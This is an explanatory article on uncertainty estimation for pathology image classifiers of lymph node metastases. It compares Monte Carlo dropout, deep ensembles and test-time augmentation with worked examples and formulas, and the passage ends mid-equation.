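# Monte Carlo Dropout, Deep Ensembles and Test-Time Augmentation as Uncertainty Estimators for Pathology Image Classification

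## What does it mean for a pathology classifier to be uncertain?

Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and test-time augmentation estimate how far to trust a neural network's answer about an image. An ordinary classifier makes one prediction per image, while these techniques make several and use them to compute an uncertainty score, which should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. In pathology, the study of disease in tissue, a laboratory could use this score to decide which of the network's answers a pathologist should check.

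Much of the research focuses on one diagnostic task, finding breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. A surgeon removes a node, and a laboratory cuts thin sections from it and stains them with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin colours cell nuclei purplish blue, and eosin colours the rest of the cell and the material between cells pink. A scanner then turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes CAMELYON, a public collection of such images from five Dutch medical centres. Each image has about ten billion pixels, and the metastases (secondary tumours) in it can be as small as one cell.

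The usual networks take images a few hundred pixels on each side, so software first cuts the slide into small squares, called patches or tiles, which the network classifies one by one. *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (Ahmed and Namira, 2026) used patches of 256 by 256 pixels, with about 8,000 tissue patches per slide. If the only tumour on a slide is isolated tumour cells, the annotated area may cover just one or two patches. A network that is right on 99% of healthy patches still marks about 80 patches as tumour on a healthy slide of that size.

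Take, then, a network that labels each patch as tumour or healthy. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, trained one on CAMELYON slides, using ResNet18, a standard image network of modest size. For each patch the network computes two raw numbers, *a* for tumour and *b* for healthy. A final step, the softmax, turns them into scores that add up to 1. The tumour score is

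s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If *a* exceeds *b* by 3, the tumour score is 0.95. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the network classifies the patch as tumour. With that cut-off, it classified 91.4% of 40,940 test patches correctly and about 3,500 incorrectly.

The formula does not guarantee that a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of tumour. The score reflects how strongly the patch's features favour one class under the rules the network learned in training, and those rules can be wrong. They may also not apply to the tissue at all, since the two scores add up to 1 even for tissue that is neither healthy node nor breast cancer. In *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022) had a pathologist review the areas that their best network marked as tumour on 68 slides, and 30 of the slides contained false alarms. The most common cause was histiocytes,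 a type of immune cell, followed by blood vessels and germinal centres, which are normal clusters of dividing immune cells. A pathologist can often dismiss these false alarms easily.

### Doubt from the image and doubt from the training

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image or its label, either because the patch lacks the information needed to classify it or because the experts who labelled it disagreed. Epistemic uncertainty comes from training the network on too few examples of the tissue in question. *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account for medical imaging, in which more training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

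Litjens and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a metastasis that is difficult to see in H&E but easy to find on the next section of the same node, stained for the protein cytokeratin. A network that receives only the H&E patch lacks that information, however many H&E slides it trains on. The CAMELYON annotators used the cytokeratin stain when the label was unclear from the H&E slide.

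Blur and wrong labels add to the same kind of uncertainty. *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis* (Ling, Lei and colleagues, 2024) rechecked all 1,399 CAMELYON slides, corrected wrong labels and removed 49 slides. Of the removed slides, twelve were partly out of focus, three had staining faults, and four contained areas that looked suspicious without being clearly cancer. Even a correct tumour outline leaves ambiguous patches along its edge. *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift* (Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues, 2022) therefore excluded tumour patches from its standard training if the annotated tumour covered less than a quarter of the patch.

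Lymph nodes from an armpit that has been operated on before provide an example of epistemic uncertainty. They often come with fat necrosis (dead fatty tissue) and foreign-body reactions, both part of healing. Jarkman and colleagues tested a network trained only on sentinel nodes, the first nodes that drain the tumour. On 259 tumour-free slides from larger armpit operations, it made 9,088 false detections, about 35 per slide, and the healing changes were among the causes. After the researchers retrained it with slides from their own hospital, including nine added by hand as examples of such changes, the count fell to 327. The retraining also concentrated on regions that an earlier version had got wrong, so the extra data does not explain the whole drop, but training could clearly reduce this uncertainty.

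The armpit slides are also an example of domain shift, a difference between the images a network is trained on and the images it is used on. Staining procedures, scanners and patients vary between hospitals, and how much these differences harm performance depends on their size. Jarkman and colleagues measured the share of metastases the network found, averaged over six fixed false-alarm rates. The network found 84% on Dutch test slides and 74% on sentinel nodes from a Swedish hospital, a drop that could be due to chance. On armpit dissections from the same Swedish hospital it found 50%, a statistically significant drop.

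The two-way division is disputed. The doubt about the hidden metastasis is irreducible only if the network is limited to H&E. Adding the second stain removes most of it. More generally, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) argue in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the same variability can fall into either category depending on the model and its inputs. They call the usual way of splitting an uncertainty score "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data".

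The two parts are also hard to measure separately. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) computed an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate with each of twelve methods, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For every method, the two estimates ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) argues that correlation alone proves little, because even two perfect estimators will correlate if the quantities they estimate do. Mucsányi and colleagues accept that some correlation is inevitable, since ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. That figure relies on an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which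 nobody can observe directly, so the disagreement is probably not settled.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few for all the quantities people want to measure, and starts instead from the final decision and its loss. *Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, also recommends starting from the practical task, such as abstaining, and treating the estimators as tools for it. For a pathology laboratory, this seems more useful than starting from the two categories.

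### Four jobs for one score

A laboratory might want an uncertainty score for any of four jobs. Misprediction detection uses the score to separate the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. In selective classification, the classifier decides the cases with low uncertainty and a pathologist takes the rest. Calibration means that the classifier's confidence should match how often it is right, so that about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. The fourth job is spotting unfamiliar tissue, such as a cancer type that was not in the training slides.

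Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, observe that largely separate research fields grew up around tasks such as detecting unfamiliar images and detecting mispredictions. Each field has its own tests, although all state the same goal of catching a classifier's failures. These tests can conflict on a single patch. Suppose a healthy patch comes from a scanner that was absent from training, and the network labels it correctly. A test for unfamiliar images rewards a high uncertainty score on that patch, while a test for mispredictions penalises it. If the network instead calls an ordinary cluster of histiocytes tumour, the misprediction test rewards a high score and the test for unfamiliar images penalises it.

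Mucsányi and colleagues found that some methods did one job well and another badly. A method based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, was the best at separating artificially corrupted photographs from clean ones, probably because it was the only method fitted to that corruption. Among the clean photographs, it did not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, greatly improved calibration but not error detection. With two classes it cannot improve error detection, because the division moves all scores towards 0.5 or all scores away from it, which leaves the patches in the same order of uncertainty.

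This ranking of methods comes from photographs and may not hold for tissue images. Even on a second collection of photographs, the ranking was substantially different for nine of thirteen tasks.

### Ten patches, three measures

The usual measure for misprediction detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Papers also use AUROC to evaluate the classifier itself, where it equals the chance that a randomly chosen tumour patch gets a higher tumour score than a randomly chosen healthy patch. The two figures can differ widely for the same network.

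Suppose the network has labelled ten patches, ranked from most to least uncertain, and its two errors are at ranks 1 and 4. Pairing each error with each of the eight correct answers gives 16 pairs. The error at rank 1 is more uncertain than all eight correct answers. The error at rank 4 is more uncertain than six of them, because ranks 2 and 3 are correct answers. The error is therefore the more uncertain of the two in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875.

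For selective classification there is the accuracy-reject curve. It plots the accuracy on the patches that the classifier keeps against the share that it rejects, beginning with the most uncertain. The same ten patches give these points:

| Patches rejected | Patches kept | Errors among them | Error rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
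| 3 | 7 | 1 | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Rejecting the second and third patches raises the error rate slightly, because the network had classified both correctly. Removing both errors means sending four patches in ten to a pathologist. Mehrtens and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it. Unlike AUROC, this area also depends directly on the classifier's accuracy before any patches are rejected.

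Expected calibration error (ECE) needs the confidence values as well as their order, confidence being the softmax score of the class that the network chose. The calculation sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the patches:

ECE = Σ (patches in bin / all patches) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

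Suppose there are two confidence bins, divided at 0.75. The five most uncertain patches fall in the lower bin, with an average confidence of 0.70, and the other five fall in the upper bin, with an average of 0.95. Three of the five answers in the lower bin are right, so accuracy is 0.60 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. All five answers in the upper bin are right, so the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. Suppose a second network gives the same answers and ranks the patches in the same order, but all ten of its confidences are above 0.75, with an average of 0.95. All ten patches then fall in the upper bin, where accuracy is 0.80, and the ECE is 0.15. This is twice the first network's ECE, but the AUROC and the accuracy-reject curve are unchanged.

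### The baseline and its three rivals

The single-network baseline reads uncertainty from the softmax score of one network after one forward pass, that is, one run of the patch through the network. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues compute it as

u = 1 − 2(s − 0.5)²

where *s* is the tumour score. The result is 1 when *s* is 0.5 and falls to 0.5 when *s* is 0 or 1. Tumour scores of 0.95 and 0.05 both give about 0.6, so a patch of histiocytes with a tumour score of 0.95 passes as a fairly safe answer. Lambert and colleagues add that a softmax score takes no account of doubt about the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

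Monte Carlo dropout runs the patch through one network many times, switching off a random subset of its units on each pass. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks of the same design that started training from different random weights. Test-time augmentation runs altered copies of the patch (flipped, rotated or recoloured) through one unchanged network. All three need more computation than the baseline, the plain softmax score, which is hard to beat. It performed best overall in a large benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues that included CAMELYON17 patches and several scores from Monte Carlo dropout.

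## How do Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles vary the network?

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both leave the patch unchanged and vary the weights of the network that classifies it.

### Monte Carlo dropout step by step

Researchers introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. Each layer of a network consists of units, which each compute one number from the previous layer's outputs. For every image during training, the software draws a random mask that assigns each unit a one or a zero, and switches off the units that get a zero. The dropout rate is the probability of a zero. Each training step therefore adjusts a thinned version of the network, which favours weights that give the right answer whichever units are missing.

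Normally, dropout stops when training ends. All units are then active, with the weights rescaled to compensate, and the network gives the same prediction for a patch every time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on:

1. Train the classifier with dropout.
2. Run the patch through it T times, drawing new masks for each pass.
3. Average the T softmax scores to get the final score.
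4. Compute the uncertainty from that average or from the differences between the passes.

Suppose that four units feed the last layer, and that they add 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1 to the gap between the raw numbers for tumour and healthy. The gap is 3, so the tumour score without dropout is 0.95. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the software doubles the contributions of the remaining units to make up for the missing ones. Four passes might go like this:

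| Units left on | Gap | Tumour score |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 7 | 0.999 |
| Second and third | 4 | 0.98 |
| First and fourth | 2 | 0.88 |
| Third and fourth | −1 | 0.27 |

The average gap is still 3, but the average score is only 0.78. A score near 1 can fall much further than it can rise, so the one pass with a negative gap lowers the average score more than the passes with large positive gaps raise it. Monte Carlo dropout can therefore change the classifier's confidence as well as provide a measure of spread.

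Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They trained a small network with a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer, then ran 100 passes on each of twelve images of a 1, rotated by increasing angles. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. The scores for the two images classified as 5 varied widely from pass to pass, and Gal and Ghahramani suggest that a person should label such images.

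### Why dropout might approximate Bayesian inference

The procedure so far is a recipe. Gal and Ghahramani's main contribution was an argument that it approximates Bayesian inference, which treats the right weights as unknown and gives every possible setting of them a probability. Write ω for all the weights and D for the training data. The calculation starts from a prior p(ω), the probabilities before any data, and updates it to the posterior:

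p(ω | D) ∝ p(D | ω) p(ω)

Settings that fit the training labels well gain probability. The prediction *y* for a new patch *x* is then the average over all settings, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

If only two weight settings were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and tumour scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the predicted tumour score would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A real network has millions of weights, so nobody can compute the integral exactly.

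Variational inference is a standard way round this. It replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω), chosen to be as close to the posterior as possible. Gal and Ghahramani chose the distribution that dropout produces. For layer *i* it is

Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ)

where Mᵢ holds the learned weights and zᵢ is the mask, each entry of which is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise. (Here pᵢ is the chance of keeping a unit, so it equals one minus the dropout rate.) Multiplying by the mask sets the weights attached to the dropped units to zero. Drawing a mask is therefore the same as drawing a set of weights from q.

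The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = ∫ q(ω) log [q(ω) / p(ω | D)] dω

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when q favours weights that the posterior considers improbable. The formula contains the unknown posterior, but minimising it is equivalent to minimising

−∫ q(ω) log p(D | ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

since the two expressions differ only by a constant. Both terms of the second expression turn out to be familiar. The first is the average misfit between the masked networks and the training labels. Drawing one mask per training image gives an unbiased estimate of it, and for a classifier this estimate is the ordinary training loss with dropout. The second term penalises q for straying from the prior. With a Gaussian prior it is approximately a constant times the sum of the squared weights, a penalty called weight decay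 that many training recipes already include.

By this argument, training a network with dropout and weight decay already fits q to the posterior. Averaging T passes at test time then estimates the integral, with q in place of the posterior. Much of the method's appeal comes from the prospect of getting Bayesian uncertainty from networks that people have already trained.

### What the argument assumes

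Strictly, the posterior in the derivation belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. A network with many units can approximate this model. Gal and Ghahramani add that the same steps work as variational inference in an ordinary network with random weights. Both versions need a Gaussian prior, layers wide enough for the weight-decay approximation to hold, and dropout before every layer of weights. Omitting dropout from a layer amounts to treating that layer's weights as known. Most image networks omit it from many layers because ordinary dropout after convolutions, the filtering steps that extract image features, had performed worse in some designs.

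The amount of weight decay also has to match the prior. For a classifier, the derivation requires

λ = p l² / (2N)

where λ is the weight decay, *p* the chance of keeping a unit, N the number of training images and *l* a length that sets the width of the prior. In practice people usually choose λ for accuracy. Some value of *l* will always make the equation true, but it need not correspond to anything that anyone believed about the weights beforehand.

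A bigger difficulty is that even the closest available q may be far from the posterior. Training adjusts the weights Mᵢ, but the user normally fixes the dropout rate. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) argues that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, and that dropout is more plausibly seen as an ensemble of thinned networks with shared weights if the rate is not tuned to the data.

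One of Gal and Ghahramani's experiments partly answers this objection. They fitted networks to about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Early in training the lower rate gave less uncertainty, but by the end the two estimates were almost indistinguishable, apparently because the learned weights had compensated for the rate. This was one small curve-fitting task, so relying on the same compensation in a tissue classifier would be risky. Versions of dropout that learn a separate rate for each layer, described in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), address the objection more directly.

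Even if the whole argument holds, the uncertainty is not necessarily calibrated. Gal and Ghahramani point out that its scale depends on the prior and the type of unit in the network. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists later challenges to the Bayesian reading.

### Three settings for the user to choose

In Monte Carlo dropout, the user sets the dropout rate, the layers it applies to and the number of passes. The rate matters most because it controls both how strongly dropout limits overfitting and how large the estimated uncertainty is, as Gillis and Trappenberg note. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.5 for the digits but 0.05 and 0.005 for networks with only 50 units. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a systematic search in which accuracy peaked at rates between 0.08 and 0.18, and the final choice was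 0.125. The rate that gives the best accuracy may not be the one that best exposes errors.

The astronomical classifier had dropout throughout, while the digit network had it only before the last layer. Using dropout only there takes much less computation, because the software can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the final step, but according to Gillis and Trappenberg, it recovers only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network. Many image networks, including standard residual networks such as ResNet18, have no dropout layers, so the user has to add some and retrain.

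The number of passes is the easiest setting to choose. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth plots but found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate of the average. More passes reduce the random error from sampling masks, but the computation increases in proportion. There is no comparable rule for choosing the dropout rate or which layers use dropout, and Lambert and colleagues report that finding the best combination is not straightforward.

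### Deep ensembles step by step

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative. For a classifier the recipe is:

1. Create M networks of the same design, each with different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
2. Train each network separately on the full training set, with the images in a different random order.
3. Run the patch once through each network.
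4. Average the M softmax scores, giving every network equal weight.

The training loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a network minimises its expected loss by predicting the true probabilities. The usual loss for classifiers is one. The original method also included optional adversarial training, which adds images altered slightly to increase the loss. This helped only on some datasets.

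Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a different random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their ensembles worse. It is unnecessary for neural networks because different starting weights already lead them to different solutions.

Suppose one network gives a patch of histiocytes a tumour score of 0.95, and four others give it 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The average is 0.55, so the ensemble still classifies the patch as tumour, but with so little confidence that a laboratory would probably send it to a pathologist.

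Averaging also guarantees that the loss of the combined prediction is never greater than the average loss of the members. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) considers this perhaps the most important property of ensembles. If two networks assign scores of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class, their losses, the negative logarithms of those scores, are 0.11 and 1.20, with an average of 0.65. The averaged score is 0.6, and its loss is 0.51. The better network alone has a lower loss than the average prediction, so the guarantee helps most when nobody knows in advance which network is right. The guarantee also applies to the passes of Monte Carlo dropout, so it cannot explain any difference between the two methods.

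Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on handwritten digits, using as many dropout passes as there were networks in the ensemble. The ensemble had higher accuracy and lower loss. They then mixed in images of letters, which the networks could only classify as digits, so every answer was wrong. Monte Carlo dropout was still highly confident about some of the letters, and the ensemble was much less prone to this.

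### Why separately trained networks disagree

Networks with the same design and the same training images can still learn different things. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, explain this with the loss landscape, which pictures every setting of the weights as a point on a map and the training loss as the height of the ground. Training moves downhill from a random starting point. The landscape has many valleys of similar depth, and networks from different valleys can fit the training data about equally well while giving different answers on new images.

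Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared networks by the angle between their weight vectors and by the share of images they classified differently. Versions of one network saved at different points in a single training run were similar on both measures. Networks trained from different starting weights had weight vectors almost at right angles and classified far more images differently.

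The researchers then sampled new networks around a single trained one, using dropout and three other techniques. When they plotted each network's predictions as a point on a plane, the samples stayed close to the original network and did not reach the networks from other training runs.

Heavy dropout increases disagreement simply by making a network less accurate. Fort and colleagues therefore measured diversity by dividing the share of differing predictions by the sampled network's error rate. A network with 90% accuracy that changes 8% of the predictions has a diversity of 0.8. Separately trained networks combined accuracy and diversity better than any samples from one network, and the gap grew with harder tasks and stronger networks. The result also held on ImageNet.

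A further test measured how much predictions disagreed on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all predictions agree, was 0.384 between separate training runs, 0.153 between saved versions from one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for samples around one trained network. These figures do not include dropout, so the evidence against dropout comes from the comparisons on ordinary photographs.

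Dropout can stay in one valley even though Gal and Ghahramani describe their distribution q as having many modes, or peaks. They are describing the weights: each mask gives a distinct set, so q has many peaks. Fort and colleagues count modes by the networks' predictions, which are nearly the same across masks.

The valleys are in fact connected. The loss rises steeply on a straight line between two trained networks, but earlier research had found winding paths between them along which it stays low. Fort and colleagues confirmed this and found that the predictions change along such a path even though the loss hardly does.

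Random starting weights contributed more to the disagreement between networks than the random order of the images. This matters in pathology if a laboratory starts all five networks from the same pretrained weights to save time. Fort and colleagues did not test that shortcut, but they compared separate ResNet18 networks with networks from a method that repeatedly restarts training within one run. They found that the networks from one run were significantly less diverse, and they attribute this to the shared start.

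A formula from the same research gives a ceiling on how much disagreement to expect between tissue classifiers. If two networks each classify 91.4% of patches correctly, like the ResNet18 described earlier, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 2 × 0.914 × 0.086 = 15.7% of patches. Separately trained networks did not reach the ceiling on the photographs, and they are unlikely to reach it on tissue, since some patches are hard for any network.

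### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call deep ensembles non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and includes others only because the data have not yet ruled them out. An ensemble combines networks into a model more powerful than its members, which can help even when no single network could be correct.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues the opposite. With enough data, the members of a deep ensemble would converge on one solution, as a Bayesian average does. With less data, a few networks from different valleys may estimate the Bayesian integral better than many samples from one valley. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that the integral can be estimated well without samples from the posterior, just as the area under a curve can be estimated well from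 a few well-placed points.

Deep ensembles do not meet the stricter standard of reproducing the posterior over the network's weights. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* points out that even an infinitely large ensemble would not do so, because its members all lie at minima of the loss and the posterior also covers the weights around those minima. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) accepts the ensemble as an approximation that replaces the posterior with a set of isolated points.

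Two later papers look for an exact connection. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, start from a single problem, which is to find the distribution Q over weights that minimises

∫ ℓ(θ) dQ(θ) + λ D(Q, P)

Here ℓ is the training loss for weights θ, D measures the distance between Q and a reference distribution P, and λ sets the importance of that distance. When ℓ is the usual loss, λ is 1, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution is the Bayesian posterior. Without the distance term, every mixture of the best-fitting networks is equally good, so nothing determines how much weight each network should get.

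*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proves that ensembles are exactly Bayesian if the prior may be learned from the data. A completely flexible prior that maximises the probability of the training data puts all its weight on the networks that fit best. Because those networks all fit equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. An equal-weight average of best-fitting networks is therefore an exact Bayesian average.

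The theorem assumes that training reaches the best possible fit, which real training may not do. A prior that puts all its weight on one best-fitting network also satisfies the theorem's conditions. By this standard a single network is Bayesian too, so the theorem cannot explain why five networks are better than one. Fort and colleagues' experiments explain more because they measure the disagreement between networks that makes averaging useful.

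### Why diversity matters more than the number of passes

Imagine that a laboratory repeated its whole procedure many times, collecting new slides and training again each time. The tumour score for a given patch would vary between repetitions. Call the variance of a single prediction s² (*s* is now a standard deviation and no longer the tumour score). Within one repetition, the members of an ensemble share their training slides, so their predictions are correlated. The passes of Monte Carlo dropout share the slides and one set of trained weights as well, so their correlation should be higher. If every pair of M predictions has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

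s² (r + (1 − r)/M)

The second part shrinks as M grows, but the first part stays. With unlimited predictions the variance is still *r* times s². The table gives the share of s² that remains, for two correlations chosen purely as illustrations:

| Predictions averaged | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.90 |

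Averaging five predictions with a correlation of 0.3 leaves 0.44 of the variance of a single prediction, while averaging fifty with a correlation of 0.9 leaves 0.90. Adding networks to real ensembles also brings diminishing returns. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

Correlation between predictions also makes uncertainty look smaller than it is. On average, the variance the laboratory observes among its M predictions is s²(1 − *r*), which is 70% of the true variance when *r* is 0.3 and 10% when *r* is 0.9. Extra passes make the estimate of this observed variance more precise but do not bring its average closer to the true variance. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* identifies correlation between samples as a weakness of Monte Carlo dropout. Ensembles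 can have the same problem. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

Ensemble members may be moderately correlated. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the randomness of training contributed more to epistemic uncertainty than the choice of training data did. If that also holds for tissue scores, members should share less than half of the variance, so *r* should be below 0.5. The paper also suggests that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than adding data would.

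That advice needs care in pathology because the experiments only varied which examples came from one source, whereas a pathology training set may lack a whole type of tissue. Retraining on local slides removed most of the false detections on Jarkman and colleagues' armpit slides. Five networks that had never trained on healing tissue might all have made the same mistakes, and no method of averaging their predictions would have revealed the problem.

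### What each method costs

The table includes the single-network baseline and test-time augmentation for comparison. T is the number of dropout passes, M the number of networks in the ensemble and K the number of altered copies of the image.

| Method | Networks trained | Networks stored | Passes per image | Works with a finished classifier unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-network baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
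| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | T | Only if its training included dropout |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M | No, although it can serve as one of the M networks |
| Test-time augmentation | 1 | 1 | K | Yes |

Deep ensembles require more computation than Monte Carlo dropout to train, but can require less in daily use. For a slide with 8,000 patches, an ensemble of five networks needs 40,000 passes, whereas Monte Carlo dropout with fifty passes per patch needs 400,000, unless dropout is only in the last layer, in which case the earlier layers run just once per patch. Running the passes in parallel shortens the wait for both methods but doesn't reduce the computation.

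Several ensemble methods use fewer computing resources by sharing weights instead of training each network separately, and most lose diversity as a result. Gillis and Trappenberg describe BatchEnsemble, which stores one set of weights and a small adjustment for each member. In recent tests, its members made nearly identical predictions. Snapshot ensembles save several versions of a network during one training run, and these usually stay in the same region of low loss. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite research that achieved much of the benefit of a full ensemble with fewer resources, and they note that ensembles have less of an advantage when the individual networks are well calibrated.

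A laboratory with spare computing power can combine the two methods by running dropout passes through every member of an ensemble. Fort and colleagues found that sampling around each network improved on separate training alone, but separate training contributed more. The combination needs M × T passes per patch, or 250 for five networks with fifty passes each.

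## How does test-time augmentation vary the image?

Test-time augmentation varies the patch while keeping the network's weights fixed. Image networks are commonly trained on flipped, rotated or recoloured copies of their training images so that such changes affect their predictions less. Test-time augmentation applies similar changes to copies of a new patch and compares the network's scores for them.

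### Fifty copies of one patch

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random alteration that should not change the diagnosis, such as a quarter turn with slightly paler colours.
2. Apply it to the patch and run the altered copy through the trained network.
3. Repeat until there are K copies, each with its own alteration.
4. Average the K softmax scores to get the final score, and compute the uncertainty from that average or from the differences between the copies.

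In symbols, the average tumour score for a patch *x* is

s̄ = (1/K) Σ s(Tₖ(x))

where Tₖ is the k-th alteration and *s* is the network's tumour score.

For their lymph node patches, Pocevičiūtė and colleagues set K to 50, to match their number of dropout passes. They drew the alterations from these ranges:

| Alteration | Range |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | Probability of 0.5 |
| Rotation | Multiples of 90 degrees |
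| Scaling | 0.8 to 1.2 times the original size |
| Hue and saturation | Shifts of −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Brightness | 0.65 to 1.35 times the original |
| Contrast | 0.5 to 1.5 times the original |
| Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of 0 to 0.1 |

They trained the network with the same alterations, as is usual. Fifty copies may be more than necessary. In *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) used networks to outline fetal brains and brain tumours in MRI scans. Accuracy levelled off at about 20 copies for the fetal brains and 40 for the tumours.

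### Why flips and quarter turns give only eight views

Test-time augmentation suits tissue because a patch has no natural "up". A technician can lay a section on the glass at any angle, so pathologists ignore its orientation. An upside-down patch of lymph node still looks ordinary, unlike an upside-down photograph of a car. Flips and quarter turns also only move pixels, so they do not blur the image as a 15-degree turn would.

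However, these exact changes give only eight views of a square patch, four orientations of the original and four of its mirror image. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) used six of them (the original, two flips and three rotations) and describes them as covering the symmetry group of the square, although the full group also contains the reflections across the two diagonals. In outlining blood vessels in retinal photographs, the variance between the six views still separated wrong pixels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for thirty passes of Monte Carlo dropout.

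Fifty random draws from eight views would use each view about six times. The network gives a repeated view the same score each time, so running each view once takes less computation and gives the exact average over all eight. More variety has to come from changing the pixel values, which is less certain to preserve the diagnosis.

Scaling changes the apparent size of nuclei, which carries information because a scanner records tissue at a known magnification. *A generalized deep learning framework for whole-slide image segmentation and analysis* (Khened, Kori et al., 2021) includes nuclear size among the features that software can compare with normal cells to detect invasive tumours. Scaling a patch by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2 multiplies the apparent area of each nucleus by 0.64 to 1.44, so a healthy cell in an enlarged copy could look slightly more like a cancer cell.

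### The aleatoric reading

Ayhan and Berens (2018) used test-time augmentation on photographs of the retina and interpreted disagreement between the predictions for the altered copies as aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that comes from the image itself. Other researchers adopted this interpretation. For instance, *Direct Classification of Type 2 Diabetes From Retinal Fundus Images* (2019) measured aleatoric uncertainty as the variance in predictions across 30 altered copies, and tested the effect of setting aside the most uncertain images for referral.

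Wang and colleagues supplied a theory for it. They treat an image X as one of many that a scanner could have recorded of the same object:

X = T_β(X₀) + e

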